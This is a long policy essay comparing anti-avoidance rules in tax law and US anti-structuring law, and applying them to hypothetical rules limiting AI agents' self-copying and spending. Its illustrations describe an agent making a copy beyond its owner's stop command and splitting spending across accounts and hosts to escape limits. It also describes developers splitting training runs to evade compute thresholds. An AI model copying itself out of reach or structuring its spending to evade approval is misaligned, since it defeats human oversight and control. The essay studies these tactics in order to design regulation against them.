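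Canada's rule is section 245 of the Income Tax Act. In the form that Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts (2023) describe, it applied to transactions whose primary purpose was a tax benefit and that misused or abused the Act. The Supreme Court of Canada explained how to apply it in Canada Trustco (2005). A court must decide whether there was a tax benefit, whether the transaction lacked a good enough purpose apart from tax, and whether it was abusive. The taxpayer has to disprove the first two points and the government has to prove abuse, so the taxpayer wins if abuse is unclear. Canada Trustco, a mortgage company, had bought about $120 million of truck trailers, leased them back to the seller and claimed depreciation. It won because the allowance depended on the cost of the equipment and it really had bought the equipment, which is much the same reason Barclays won in Mawson.

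Canada's Parliament tightened its general anti-avoidance rule in 2024. The rule can now apply when saving tax was only one of a transaction's main purposes, and a serious lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction in time.

Australia's rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, applies if someone took part in a scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit. It has no separate test of abuse. A court judges the purpose from eight matters, including the scheme's timing, its form and substance, and any change in the taxpayer's financial position. Taxpayers used to argue that without the scheme they would have done nothing, and so had saved no tax. A company called RCI won on this argument in 2011, and Parliament responded in 2013 by telling courts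 to disregard tax when they work out what the taxpayer would otherwise have done.

Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that are "not genuine" and that have as a main purpose gaining a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the tax law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

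| | UK | Canada | Australia | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrangement | Any agreement, scheme or series of transactions, enforceable or not | A transaction or series | A scheme, including one person's course of action | An arrangement or series |
| Benefit | Any tax advantage, including delay | A reduction, avoidance or deferral of tax | Listed kinds of tax benefit | A tax advantage |
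| Purpose | One of the main purposes | One of the main purposes (before 2024, the primary purpose) | Dominant purpose | One of the main purposes |
| Abuse | Double reasonableness | Misuse or abuse of the provisions | No separate test | Defeats the law's object or purpose, and not genuine |
| Consequence | Just and reasonable adjustment, plus a 60% penalty | Reasonable denial of the benefit, plus a 25% penalty unless disclosed | Cancellation, plus a penalty of 50%, or 25% if the taxpayer's case was reasonably arguable | The state ignores the arrangement; national law sets any penalty |

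### Deans Knight

The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) best illustrates how a GAAR treats a precise legal line. The company, then called Forbes Medi-Tech, made drugs and food additives and had about $90 million of unused losses and other deductions, but too little income to use them. Section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act would have stopped most of them from passing to a new business if anyone acquired control of the company, which meant holding enough votes to elect a majority of the board.

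In 2008 an investment firm, Matco, paid $3 million for debt that it could convert into 79% of a company's equity but only 35% of the votes. The company's existing business moved to a new parent company, and Matco looked for a new business to put into the shell. It found a fund manager, Deans Knight, which used the company to raise $100 million from the public in 2009 and invested the money in corporate bonds. The company then deducted its old losses from the bond income.

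Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman’s GAAR crackdown* reports that the company had claimed nearly $65 million of losses, along with other tax credits, to reduce its tax for 2009 to 2012. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, neither this tax benefit nor the purpose of the transactions was in dispute. The court only had to decide whether the transactions were abusive, which it considered in two stages.

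The seven judges in the majority held that Parliament enacted section 111(5) to stop people from acquiring unrelated companies and using those companies' losses against income from another business, for the benefit of new shareholders (EY, *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight*, 2023). They then compared that purpose with what had happened. Matco never held a majority of the votes, but its contract let it choose the new business and restricted what the company could do in the meantime. Matco had achieved the "functional equivalent" of control, in the words of the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, and the company lost the deductions.

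Justice Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had chosen a test of voting control for its certainty and that the majority was replacing it with something looser. Her objection has some force. The appeal court had used a test of "actual control", which MLT Aikins' *Recent SCC decision shows a willingness by the court to interpret GAAR* describes as "a novel and unclear concept". The Supreme Court majority avoided that phrase and relied on the section's purpose, but a lawyer advising an investor in Matco's position would still find it hard to say how much influence a 35% shareholder may have.

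Parliament has since added a specific rule against such deals, section 256.1. It can apply when an investor holds more than 75% of the value of a company's shares without controlling it, a threshold that Matco's 79% would have exceeded. A GAAR and specific rules can work together, with the general rule covering a gap until the legislature closes it. Here the gap stayed open for about five years, and the dispute over the money lasted until 2023.

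A ban on an AI agent making "a copy of itself" resembles a legal threshold set at 50% of the votes. Both are easy to apply, but someone can comply with either and still obtain nearly everything the law was meant to withhold. A court with a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) can rule that such compliance is not enough, provided it can identify the purpose of the limit.

### Evidence that GAARs work

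Good evidence that GAARs reduce avoidance is scarce. A country normally applies its GAAR to every taxpayer on the same day, so researchers have no untreated group for comparison, and other reforms often take effect at about the same time. China's GAAR took effect in January 2008, under the same law that cut the main rate of company tax from 33% to 25%. The lower rate gave companies less reason to avoid tax, whether or not they feared the GAAR. The UK introduced its GAAR in 2013 and, in 2014, added a power to make users of certain schemes pay the disputed tax up front. That removed the advantage of keeping the money during years of litigation and may well have deterred more people than the GAAR did.

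GAARs do not eliminate avoidance. Canada's had been in force for twenty years when Matco made its investment. In the UK, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns "disguised remuneration", in which workers receive their pay in a form meant to escape income tax. The panel found that the arrangements were not a reasonable course of action. People were still using such schemes years after the UK's GAAR took effect, although this does not show how many more would have used them without it.

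HMRC regards deterrence as the GAAR's main purpose, but deterrence is hard to measure from court records. A low number of cases could mean that advisers have stopped selling the worst schemes, or that HMRC finds double reasonableness too hard to prove. Tax experience therefore has not shown that a GAAR works, and the case for adopting one for AI agents rests mainly on what it allows a regulator to do once someone has found a gap.

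### Compulsory disclosure

Regulators can close only the gaps they know about, so some countries require people to report tax schemes. The UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules, in force since 2004, require promoters to tell HMRC about schemes with certain features, called hallmarks. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which users put on their tax returns. A 2018 EU directive, DAC6, requires similar reports about cross-border arrangements, generally within 30 days.

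In *Tax avoidance: tackling marketed avoidance schemes* (2012), the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, counted more than 2,000 schemes disclosed under DOTAS. It also found that HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. Disclosure lets the government change the law for the future, but HMRC still has to work case by case to recover money from people who have already used a scheme.

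Companies can also avoid disclosure rules. Since 2010, large American companies have had to list uncertain tax positions on a form if they had set money aside for them in their accounts. Using confidential tax-return data, Erin Towery found in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes* (2017) that companies set less money aside, which reduced what they had to disclose, but did not claim fewer tax benefits.

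Another weakness is that the duty to report depends on a scheme's purpose. Ross Martin's *Property incorporation schemes were not notifiable under DOTAS* reports that in 2026 a British tribunal cancelled the DOTAS numbers HMRC had given to two schemes for moving rental property into companies, holding that a tax advantage was not their main purpose. A duty to report should arguably be wider than the rule it supports, because it is meant to let the authority look at borderline cases before anyone has decided whether they are abusive.

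For agent replication, a hallmark could describe facts that an engineer can check. An operator might have to report any way of starting agents in which the new instance keeps running after the first one stops and has its own means of payment. Many harmless systems would meet this description, but reporting one would not imply wrongdoing. Towery's result suggests that the duty to report should not depend on the operator's own records. If it depended on whether the operator's risk register lists the instance as a copy, for example, some operators would stop listing copies.

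### A GAAR for the illustrative ban

A general rule to support Rules R and F might read as follows. Like them, it is an invention.

**Rule G**

1. This rule covers any step or series of steps, whether a person or an agent takes them.
2. It applies if the steps leave an agent running, or spending on its own running, without the decision by a person that Rule R or Rule F requires.
3. It must be reasonable to conclude that escaping that decision was one of the main purposes of the steps.
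4. It must also be the case that nobody could reasonably regard the steps as consistent with keeping every agent within reach of a person who can stop it.
5. The regulator may order the people responsible to stop the agent and all its copies, and may impose a civil penalty.

The shop in the earlier example has an agent, Clerk, that answers customers' questions. In January the owner signs a form approving "any copy that Clerk finds useful this year". In March Clerk starts 36 extra instances in the shop's own hosting account to handle a sale, and one copy on another company's server, where the shop's stop command doesn't reach. Rule R requires a person's prior approval, and the owner can produce a signed form for all 37.

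The form and the copying together are a series of steps. Their result is 37 copies that nobody considered individually, which is arguably not the decision that Rule R requires. On purpose, the owner says that the form was for convenience. Rule G follows the British test, so what the owner had in mind is not decisive, and a form with no limit on number or place has little use except to avoid asking again. The owner might well escape under Australia's test, because convenience could be the dominant purpose and avoiding the ban a minor one. (Whose purpose counts when the agent itself designed the steps is a harder matter.)

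The double reasonableness test of abuse would protect the 36 instances, because many people would regard approving them in advance as sensible when one command stops them all. It is hard to see how anyone could say the same about the copy on the other server. The regulator could order the owner to stop that copy and leave the 36 instances alone. Similarly, when HMRC decides what a taxpayer would have done without an abusive scheme, it picks the most likely alternative, even if another would raise more tax. Here the owner would most likely have approved the extra instances for the sale if Clerk had asked.

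Rule G should not be used to rewrite limits that the legislature chose. An operator whose agent needs and spends $990 a day has used the freedom that Rule F gives. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* discusses a case in which the Court of Appeal in England made a comparable point about a tax treaty. Lady Justice Falk said that using an advantage the treaty specifically confers cannot automatically trigger an anti-abuse rule, and that "something more is required".

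### Undoing the result

A tax GAAR has an advantage over Rule G because the harm it deals with is unpaid tax. The authority can recalculate the bill, add interest and put everyone roughly where they should have been.

Stopping the copy on the other server restores much less. By the time the order arrives, the copy may have passed customers' data to someone else or used the shop's accounts to sign contracts. It may also have started further copies, which an order naming one server would leave running. Rule F is closer to tax, because a regulator can add up the spending and recover an equal amount from the operator, though the agent will already have had the running time the money bought.

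A legislature that copied British procedure unchanged would make this worse. HMRC's adjustments under the GAAR take effect only after it completes the required steps, including a 45-day period for the taxpayer to respond and, in a standard case, a referral to the panel. If the number of copies doubled every week, one copy would become more than 80 in those 45 days.

Agents therefore need the reverse order, with shutdown first and review by the panel and the courts afterwards. The stop order would cover every copy and require the operator to list the copies it knows about. Regulators make mistakes, and an innocent shop could lose its agent in the middle of a sale, but that loss is mostly money, and the state can pay compensation. Wrongly stopping an agent is therefore often easier to put right than wrongly letting it run. For exceptions such as an agent that sorts emergency calls, the regulator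 should have to arrange a substitute before it stops anything.

### Fair notice and prison

The other obstacle is that courts tolerate vagueness much less when a law carries criminal punishment than when only money is at stake. A GAAR is deliberately vague, because a precise one would have gaps of its own. Besides the rule of lenity, which helped the defendant in McBoyle, American law has a vagueness doctrine that can invalidate a criminal statute altogether. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires that a criminal law give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and not leave police and prosecutors to make up the standard as they go.

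Courts often narrow a vague law instead of striking it down. In Skilling v. United States (2010), an executive of the energy company Enron challenged a fraud statute that protected the "intangible right of honest services". The Supreme Court saved the statute by confining it to bribes and kickbacks. A court could do the same to a criminal version of Rule G, perhaps by confining it to secret copying. The offence would then not cover the blanket approval form or most of the other avoidance that Rule G was meant to reach.

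Courts do uphold some vague standards in criminal law. British juries decide whether a doctor's negligence was bad enough to be "gross", and in R v Misra (2004) the Court of Appeal held that this test was certain enough to support a manslaughter conviction. Double reasonableness would also be relatively lenient, because it covers only conduct that no reasonable person would defend. But juries in manslaughter cases can draw on a shared sense of what good care looks like, and agents that copy themselves are too new for people to have formed a similar sense about them.

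Keeping Rule G civil, like the British rule, would be safer. In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the US Supreme Court said that economic regulation faces a less strict test for vagueness, partly because businesses can ask the authorities what a rule means before they act. It added that requiring knowledge or intent can reduce a law's vagueness. This reasoning supports advance clearance, in which an operator describes a planned deployment and the regulator says whether it would object.

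The British GAAR has no clearance system, although a clearance under another tax provision can protect a taxpayer who disclosed all the facts. The government has been more willing to offer certainty where it wants investment. HMRC's *Draft guidance for the advance tax certainty service* describes a dedicated service for major investment projects. A clearance for an AI agent would be hard to keep up to date, because a new model or new tools may change what the system does. The clearance would need to name the features it relied on, such as a stop command that reaches every instance, and lapse if they changed. Operators might also submit one design after another to find the exact limit. The regulator could discourage this by ruling only on real deployments and charging for each request.

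Published examples cost less than clearances and help people who would never apply for one. HMRC published the panel's July 2026 opinion within four weeks, so that others could recognise similar arrangements. It did the same with the *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026), which concerns a scheme to reduce inheritance tax by giving company shares to an employee trust. Canada goes further by exempting taxpayers from its new penalty if they reasonably relied on official guidance or court decisions about an almost identical transaction. A similar defence would suit Rule G, since operators could copy a deployment that the regulator had already accepted.

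Choosing experts for a panel is more awkward. HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* lists six members, whom HMRC's commissioners appoint. When the first panel took office, Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) complained that tax professionals were likely to tolerate more avoidance than the public would. The July 2026 opinion went against the scheme, which is mildly reassuring, but one opinion can't settle a complaint about the panel's general outlook. An AI panel would have a worse version of this problem, because many of the people who best understand how agents run are employees or shareholders of the companies that sell them. It would help to pay some experts to work for the panel full time and to include members with a background in safety-critical industries such as aviation.

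### General clauses in the AI bills

The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress already has something like a general anti-avoidance rule, but with criminal penalties. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. Cappelletti reports that the maximum prison term of 20 years would apply only in some cases. MeriTalk explains that the "corporate death penalty" is a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

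The summary does not define "circumvent". If the word means the same as "violate", it is redundant, and courts prefer to read statutes so that every word has an effect. If it means something wider, it could cover conduct that the bill permits. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Suppose a company ends a training run at 9 × 10^24 operations because of the pause, as the threshold gives it reason to do. If the company then makes the model much stronger by a method that the count excludes, a prosecutor could plausibly call the whole plan circumvention, and the company could reply that Congress chose what to count. With 20 years in prison at stake, the rule of lenity would favour the company.

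American sanctions law offers a precedent for punishing circumvention this severely. Sanctions orders commonly forbid any transaction that "evades or avoids" their restrictions, and the statute behind most of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, also carries up to 20 years in prison. This is more acceptable because the government must prove that a defendant acted wilfully, and because a company that is unsure can ask the Treasury for guidance or a licence. The Sanders–Casar bill would eventually offer something similar. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new AI department before development and obtain its approval before public deployment. But the pause would begin at once and end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Until then, a company might have nobody to ask whether its plan counted as circumvention. The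 sponsors could fix this by requiring wilfulness, limiting the clause to civil orders during the pause, and naming an existing agency to answer questions until the department opened.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill, has a different sort of general clause. Subsection 12(2) of the committee substitute provides that advances in AI and other digital technologies "shall not be used as the basis" for a developer or deployer to engage in prohibited conduct. The clause has no penalty of its own and no purpose test. It would help against an operator who argued that an old law could not apply because software, not a person, had done the act.

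Subsection 12(2) is weak as an anti-avoidance rule, though, because it covers only conduct that is already "prohibited under the law". Avoidance is, by definition, conduct that the avoided ban does not prohibit. If Missouri enacted Rule R, the subsection would not cover the shop's blanket approval form unless a court first decided that the form was not a valid approval. To cover the form without such a ruling, the subsection would also have to apply to conduct that defeats the purpose of a prohibition without breaching it. Missouri would then have a GAAR for every law that an AI developer might break, from copyright to road traffic, with no test of abuse to limit it. A clause tied to one ban, with a stated purpose and a civil remedy, would be easier to defend in court.

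## Structuring: splitting an act to stay below a threshold

A legislature can also make one method of avoidance an offence in its own right. Structuring means splitting a transaction so that each part stays below a reporting or legal threshold. American law punishes people who split cash transactions for this purpose, even if they earned the money honestly and the bank may lawfully accept every deposit.

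### The $10,000 report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, a US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and investigators can use it to trace drug money or undeclared income. A report does not imply that the customer has done anything wrong.

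The threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the Treasury set it in 1972. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calculated that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with inflation. In real terms, the smallest transactions the rule now covers are about a seventh the size of the smallest it first covered. The number of reports has risen by about 62% since the 2002 fiscal year, and GAO thinks inflation may be part of the reason.

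In July, Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reported that members of both parties want a higher threshold. The U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), a bill that a House committee sent to the full House in March 2026, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In mid-September the Treasury was still considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The Treasury can also lower the threshold locally for a limited time. Until 1 March 2027, some money services businesses in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

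### Adding up a day's transactions

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one when it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Without this rule, a customer with $18,000 could avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. All the bank's branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

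Aggregation does not depend on the customer's purpose. In an example from FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), someone pays $5,000 into a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into an employer's account. A bank that knows the same person made both deposits must report $11,000, even if that person was not trying to avoid a report.

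The aggregation rule combines only transactions made on the same day at the same bank. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report, and neither does a customer who deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on Monday. The rule also depends on what the bank knows, so a bank that pays little attention to its customers has fewer transactions to combine.

### The structuring offence

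The Treasury had placed the duty to report on banks, not on their customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, splitting up cash to prevent a report was not a crime in several federal appeal circuits, and this hampered cases against people who laundered drug money. Congress responded in 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It makes it an offence to structure a transaction, to help someone else do so, or to attempt it, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

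The word "evading" is slightly misleading. A customer who splits a deposit has no duty to report it, and the bank breaches no duty if it has nothing above $10,000 to report. The splitting is avoidance, which section 5324 makes a crime when its purpose is to prevent a report. A café owner who deposits $9,000 each evening because that is what the till holds has done nothing wrong, but a neighbour who deposits the same sums to keep the bank from filing a report has committed a felony.

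### Ratzlaf v. United States

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and had a week to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) recounts that he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments over $10,000 but not payments by cashier's cheque, which a bank issues against its own funds. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

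The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt with them. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, one each, and backed out when staff said the bank would have to file a report. Those banks had aggregated the couple's purchases, but no bank could see what the Ratzlafs were buying from its competitors.

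Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to prevent reports. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime. A jury convicted him, and he appealed because the penalty clause at the time applied only to people "willfully violating" the law. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the banks' duty and wanted to get round it.

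Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is not always wicked. She gave the example of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might split their deposits because they fear that a report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law also tolerates splitting elsewhere. In 1873 the Court said that someone who owed $20 could lawfully pay with two $10 cheques to escape a stamp duty that began at $20.

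Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so cannot claim surprise. Most of the appeal courts that had considered the question had taken the same view. His argument is strong against Ratzlaf, whom the casino and the banks had told about the reports, but weaker against Ginsburg's business owner, who could easily know about the report without suspecting that smaller deposits might be a crime. The Treasury had considered requiring banks to tell their customers about section 5324, but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

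Congress sided with the dissenters eight months after the decision and removed the wilfulness requirement, effective 23 September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report. In the meantime, the Justice Department had to drop many pending cases, and people with earlier convictions filed a large number of petitions with the courts.

### Seizures of lawful money

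The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit over the property that requires no criminal conviction. Congress never required wilfulness for civil forfeiture, so Ratzlaf's victory would not have protected an owner whose money the government had seized.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used this power in a sample of 278 investigations. Its report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), found lawfully sourced money and no tax violation in 231 of them (83%). Another 7.5% involved lawful money but a tax violation, and only 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegal sources, according to ABA Banking Journal (2017).

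The owners in those 231 cases lost $17.3 million. Over the whole period, the government took $130.6 million in 649 investigations, and the ABA Banking Journal infers from this that law-abiding businesses lost a massive sum. Their share was probably well short of 83% of the total, because the lawful cases in the sample averaged about $75,000 each, while all 649 averaged about $201,000. If the sample was representative, lawful cases account for roughly $40 million. Some of these owners probably did split their deposits on purpose, so they may have been guilty of structuring even though they were innocent of other crimes.

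The Institute for Justice (2019), a law firm that campaigned against the seizures, represented two of the owners. The IRS had taken more than $400,000 from a family's convenience store business on Long Island, and a dairy farmer in Maryland had to fight to get $29,500 back. Prosecutors charged neither owner with a crime.

Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that the head of the IRS's criminal investigators replied to the audit that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful money. He was right about the law, because section 5324 is meant to protect the flow of reports, and the government loses a report whether the cash was earned legally or not. But investigators can find a run of deposits just under $10,000 much more easily than they can find a drug dealer, and the power to seize money on that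 evidence encourages them to pursue the easy cases.

In October 2014, the IRS stopped pursuing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Congress went further in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to conceal another crime, according to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*. The IRS must also notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can get a hearing on whether there was probable cause. These limits apply only to seizures by the IRS, and structuring lawful money is still a crime.

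### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money or is an attempt to evade the reporting rules. This requires judgement as well as a check of the amount. The minimum is $5,000 or $2,000, depending on the type of institution, according to JD Supra's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds*. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. A report can cover a pattern over weeks, so it can reveal a customer who deposits $9,000 every day, whom daily aggregation misses.

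Banks risk a penalty if they fail to report something but lose little by reporting too much, so many filed a suspicious activity report whenever a customer's deposits came close to $10,000. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published guidance saying that a bank need not file merely because transactions are at or near the threshold. It must also have some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a currency report. The bank does not have to record its reasons for deciding not to file.

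The same guidance would suit companies that host AI agents. Many careful operators would set their agents to stop at $950 a day, just under the limit in Rule F. A host that reported every such account would swamp the regulator with reports about people obeying the rule. A host would have better reason to report three accounts that each stopped at $950 and drew on the same wallet.

### Compute structuring

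People who work on AI policy have borrowed the term "structuring". Some laws use the amount of computing power ("compute") that went into training a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

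Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers to escape oversight. Suppose providers had to report any customer who used more than 10^25 operations. A developer could divide a run of 2 × 10^25 operations equally among four providers, and each would record only 5 × 10^24.

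Under the AI Act, however, splitting the training would not bring the developer in the example below the threshold, because the Act counts the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. If the developer kept quiet about exceeding the threshold, it would be evading the Act and using the splitting to conceal this. Ratzlaf, by contrast, had no reporting duty of his own, so Congress needed a separate offence to cover people like him.

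Splitting a training run used to be impractical, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Kryś and colleagues review newer methods that reduce this communication, often by as much as a factor of 500. Developers have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models performed worse than similarly sized models trained in the usual way. Kryś and colleagues conclude that compute structuring has become much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

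They also distinguish distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, where volunteers contribute computing and nobody is in charge. This matters for a structuring offence because a court can ask why an organisation chose several sites, but decentralised training may involve nobody whose purpose the court can examine.

Detecting structuring would require cloud providers to share information. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting banks' customer checks for cloud providers. American providers then had no duty to verify their customers' identity. Under the proposal, providers would identify customers who used more than a certain amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so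 they can calculate the number of operations without looking at a customer's data. The paper also called for the government to explain how providers could share information without breaking competition law.

Their proposal covered training models and left the running of finished models for later. But in a footnote they noted that an AI agent might try to acquire computing power to copy itself, so they wanted providers to make sure that whoever rents it is a legitimate legal entity.

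### What a compute threshold fails to count

Adding the pieces together works only if all the pieces are in the same unit. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to make a model more capable with little or no addition to the training computation that the law clearly counts:

- **Fine-tuning:** training a finished model further on specially chosen data. The paper recommends counting this once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation.
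- **Model reuse:** training a new model with the help of an existing one, for example on its outputs. This can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten.
- **Model expansion:** enlarging a trained model and continuing its training, which saves between 20% and 76%.
- **Heavier inference:** using more computation each time the model runs. If a developer uses 100 to 1,000 times more than the most efficient amount, a model with about a hundredth of the training computation can usually do as well.

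A developer who takes one of these routes avoids the threshold and has nothing to conceal. The paper's remedy is to count the computation that ordinary training would have needed. If a developer trains a model on another model's outputs with 2 × 10^24 operations, and this method needs a tenth of the computation of ordinary training, the model counts as 2 × 10^25 operations and exceeds the EU's threshold.

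The result of the conversion depends on the estimated saving. Suppose a developer builds a model by expansion with 5 × 10^24 operations. If expansion saved 20% of the compute, the equivalent is 5 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. If it saved 76%, the equivalent is 5 × 10^24 ÷ 0.24, or about 2 × 10^25, which is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose. A regulator could reasonably use such a range to decide which models to test, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

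An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have caught all four routes. It would also have left developers unsure whether the bill covered their model until they had tested it, and the final bill omitted it.

Rule F counts dollars, so it has a similar weakness. An agent that did odd jobs for a hosting company in return for free server time would spend nothing and could run all year. The statute could solve this by counting the market price of all the computing an agent uses, including any it gets in exchange for work.

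### Three accounts at $400 a day

Suppose that Clerk, the shop's agent, has three accounts and one day spends $400 from each on its own running. Nobody has approved the spending, which comes to:

3 × $400 = $1,200

Clerk has broken Rule F, because the limit applies to the agent and not to each account. The court needs no special doctrine to add up the three sums. The breach is hard to detect in practice if the accounts are with three hosts, because each host sees spending at 40% of the limit and has no reason to ask questions.

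An aggregation rule for hosts would need to go further than the one for banks. Each host would add up the accounts it knows belong to one agent, and report the total to a shared register if it passed a much lower figure, such as $100 a day. Clerk would then need accounts at eleven or more hosts to exceed $1,000 without appearing in the register. American banks already have a similar lower threshold. In November 1988, weeks after Ratzlaf went from bank to bank, Congress required banks to verify and record the identity of anyone who buys a cashier's cheque with $3,000 or more in cash. The register would reduce privacy, since it would hold the spending of many businesses that never came near $1,000.

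The period over which a limit applies also matters. If Clerk spends $900 at 11 p.m. and $900 at 1 a.m., it has spent $1,800 in two hours but stayed within the limit on both calendar days. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this. Spreading a $3,000 job over four days at $750 a day is different, because Clerk has slowed its spending. That is acceptable if the legislature only wanted to prevent sudden bursts of spending, but if it was worried about agents that support themselves for long periods, it should add a longer limit, such as $2,500 in any seven days, which Clerk would exceed on the fourth day.

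The alternative is a structuring offence, which would punish a person for dividing an agent's spending in order to escape the approval that Rule F requires. The two tools would treat the same spending differently:

| Spending | Would hosts' totals show a breach? | Would a structuring offence apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 from each of three accounts at one host, because the shop has three websites | Yes | No |
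| $400 at each of three hosts, to keep the total hidden | Only if the hosts share their figures | Yes |
| $750 a day for four days, because the work takes four days | No | No |
| $750 a day for four days, to avoid asking for approval | No | Yes |

The cases in the last two rows would look identical in a host's records. An investigator could tell them apart only by finding out what each operator intended, and the IRS's record suggests that many investigators would make little effort to do so. A weekly limit is better than an offence here because it treats both operators alike and makes neither a criminal.

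The rules should therefore rely mainly on aggregation. It needs no proof of purpose, so it would apply even if Clerk had opened the three accounts without anybody's instructions. A mistake would also do less harm, since the usual result would be a request for approval rather than the loss of $400,000. The case for an offence is strongest when someone uses several hosts to conceal a total, which is where aggregation is weakest. But many businesses use several hosts in case one fails, so prosecutors should have to prove that the operator knew about the approval requirement and split the spending to escape it. Hosts could make this easier to prove, and prosecution fairer, by displaying the rule when a customer opens an account.

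The $1,000 figure would also need regular review. Inflation has made the $10,000 cash rule stricter, but computing tends to get cheaper, which would make Rule F laxer. At $24 a day per agent, $1,000 pays for about 41 agents for a day. If the cost of running an agent halved, the same sum would pay for about 83.

### Which agents count as one

Calculating any of these totals requires knowing which spending belongs to the same agent. Banks face a similar question with companies. FinCEN's 2012 guidance presumes that separately incorporated businesses are different persons, even if they have the same owner, unless the facts show that they don't operate independently. A bank should look at whether they share staff and an address, and whether one company's account repeatedly pays another's bills or the owner's personal expenses. In one example, two companies with one owner share an address and continually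 mix their funds, so if one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report $11,000.

These factors apply quite well to AI agents. A host could check whether two agents share a memory and instructions, whether they draw on one wallet, and whether one pays for the other's server. The operator's six agents, which each spend $900 a day and share one memory and one bank balance, would count as a single agent spending $5,400 a day. If the shop also rented a bookkeeping agent from another supplier, with its own budget and no access to Clerk's memory, that agent and Clerk would count separately even though they have the same owner.

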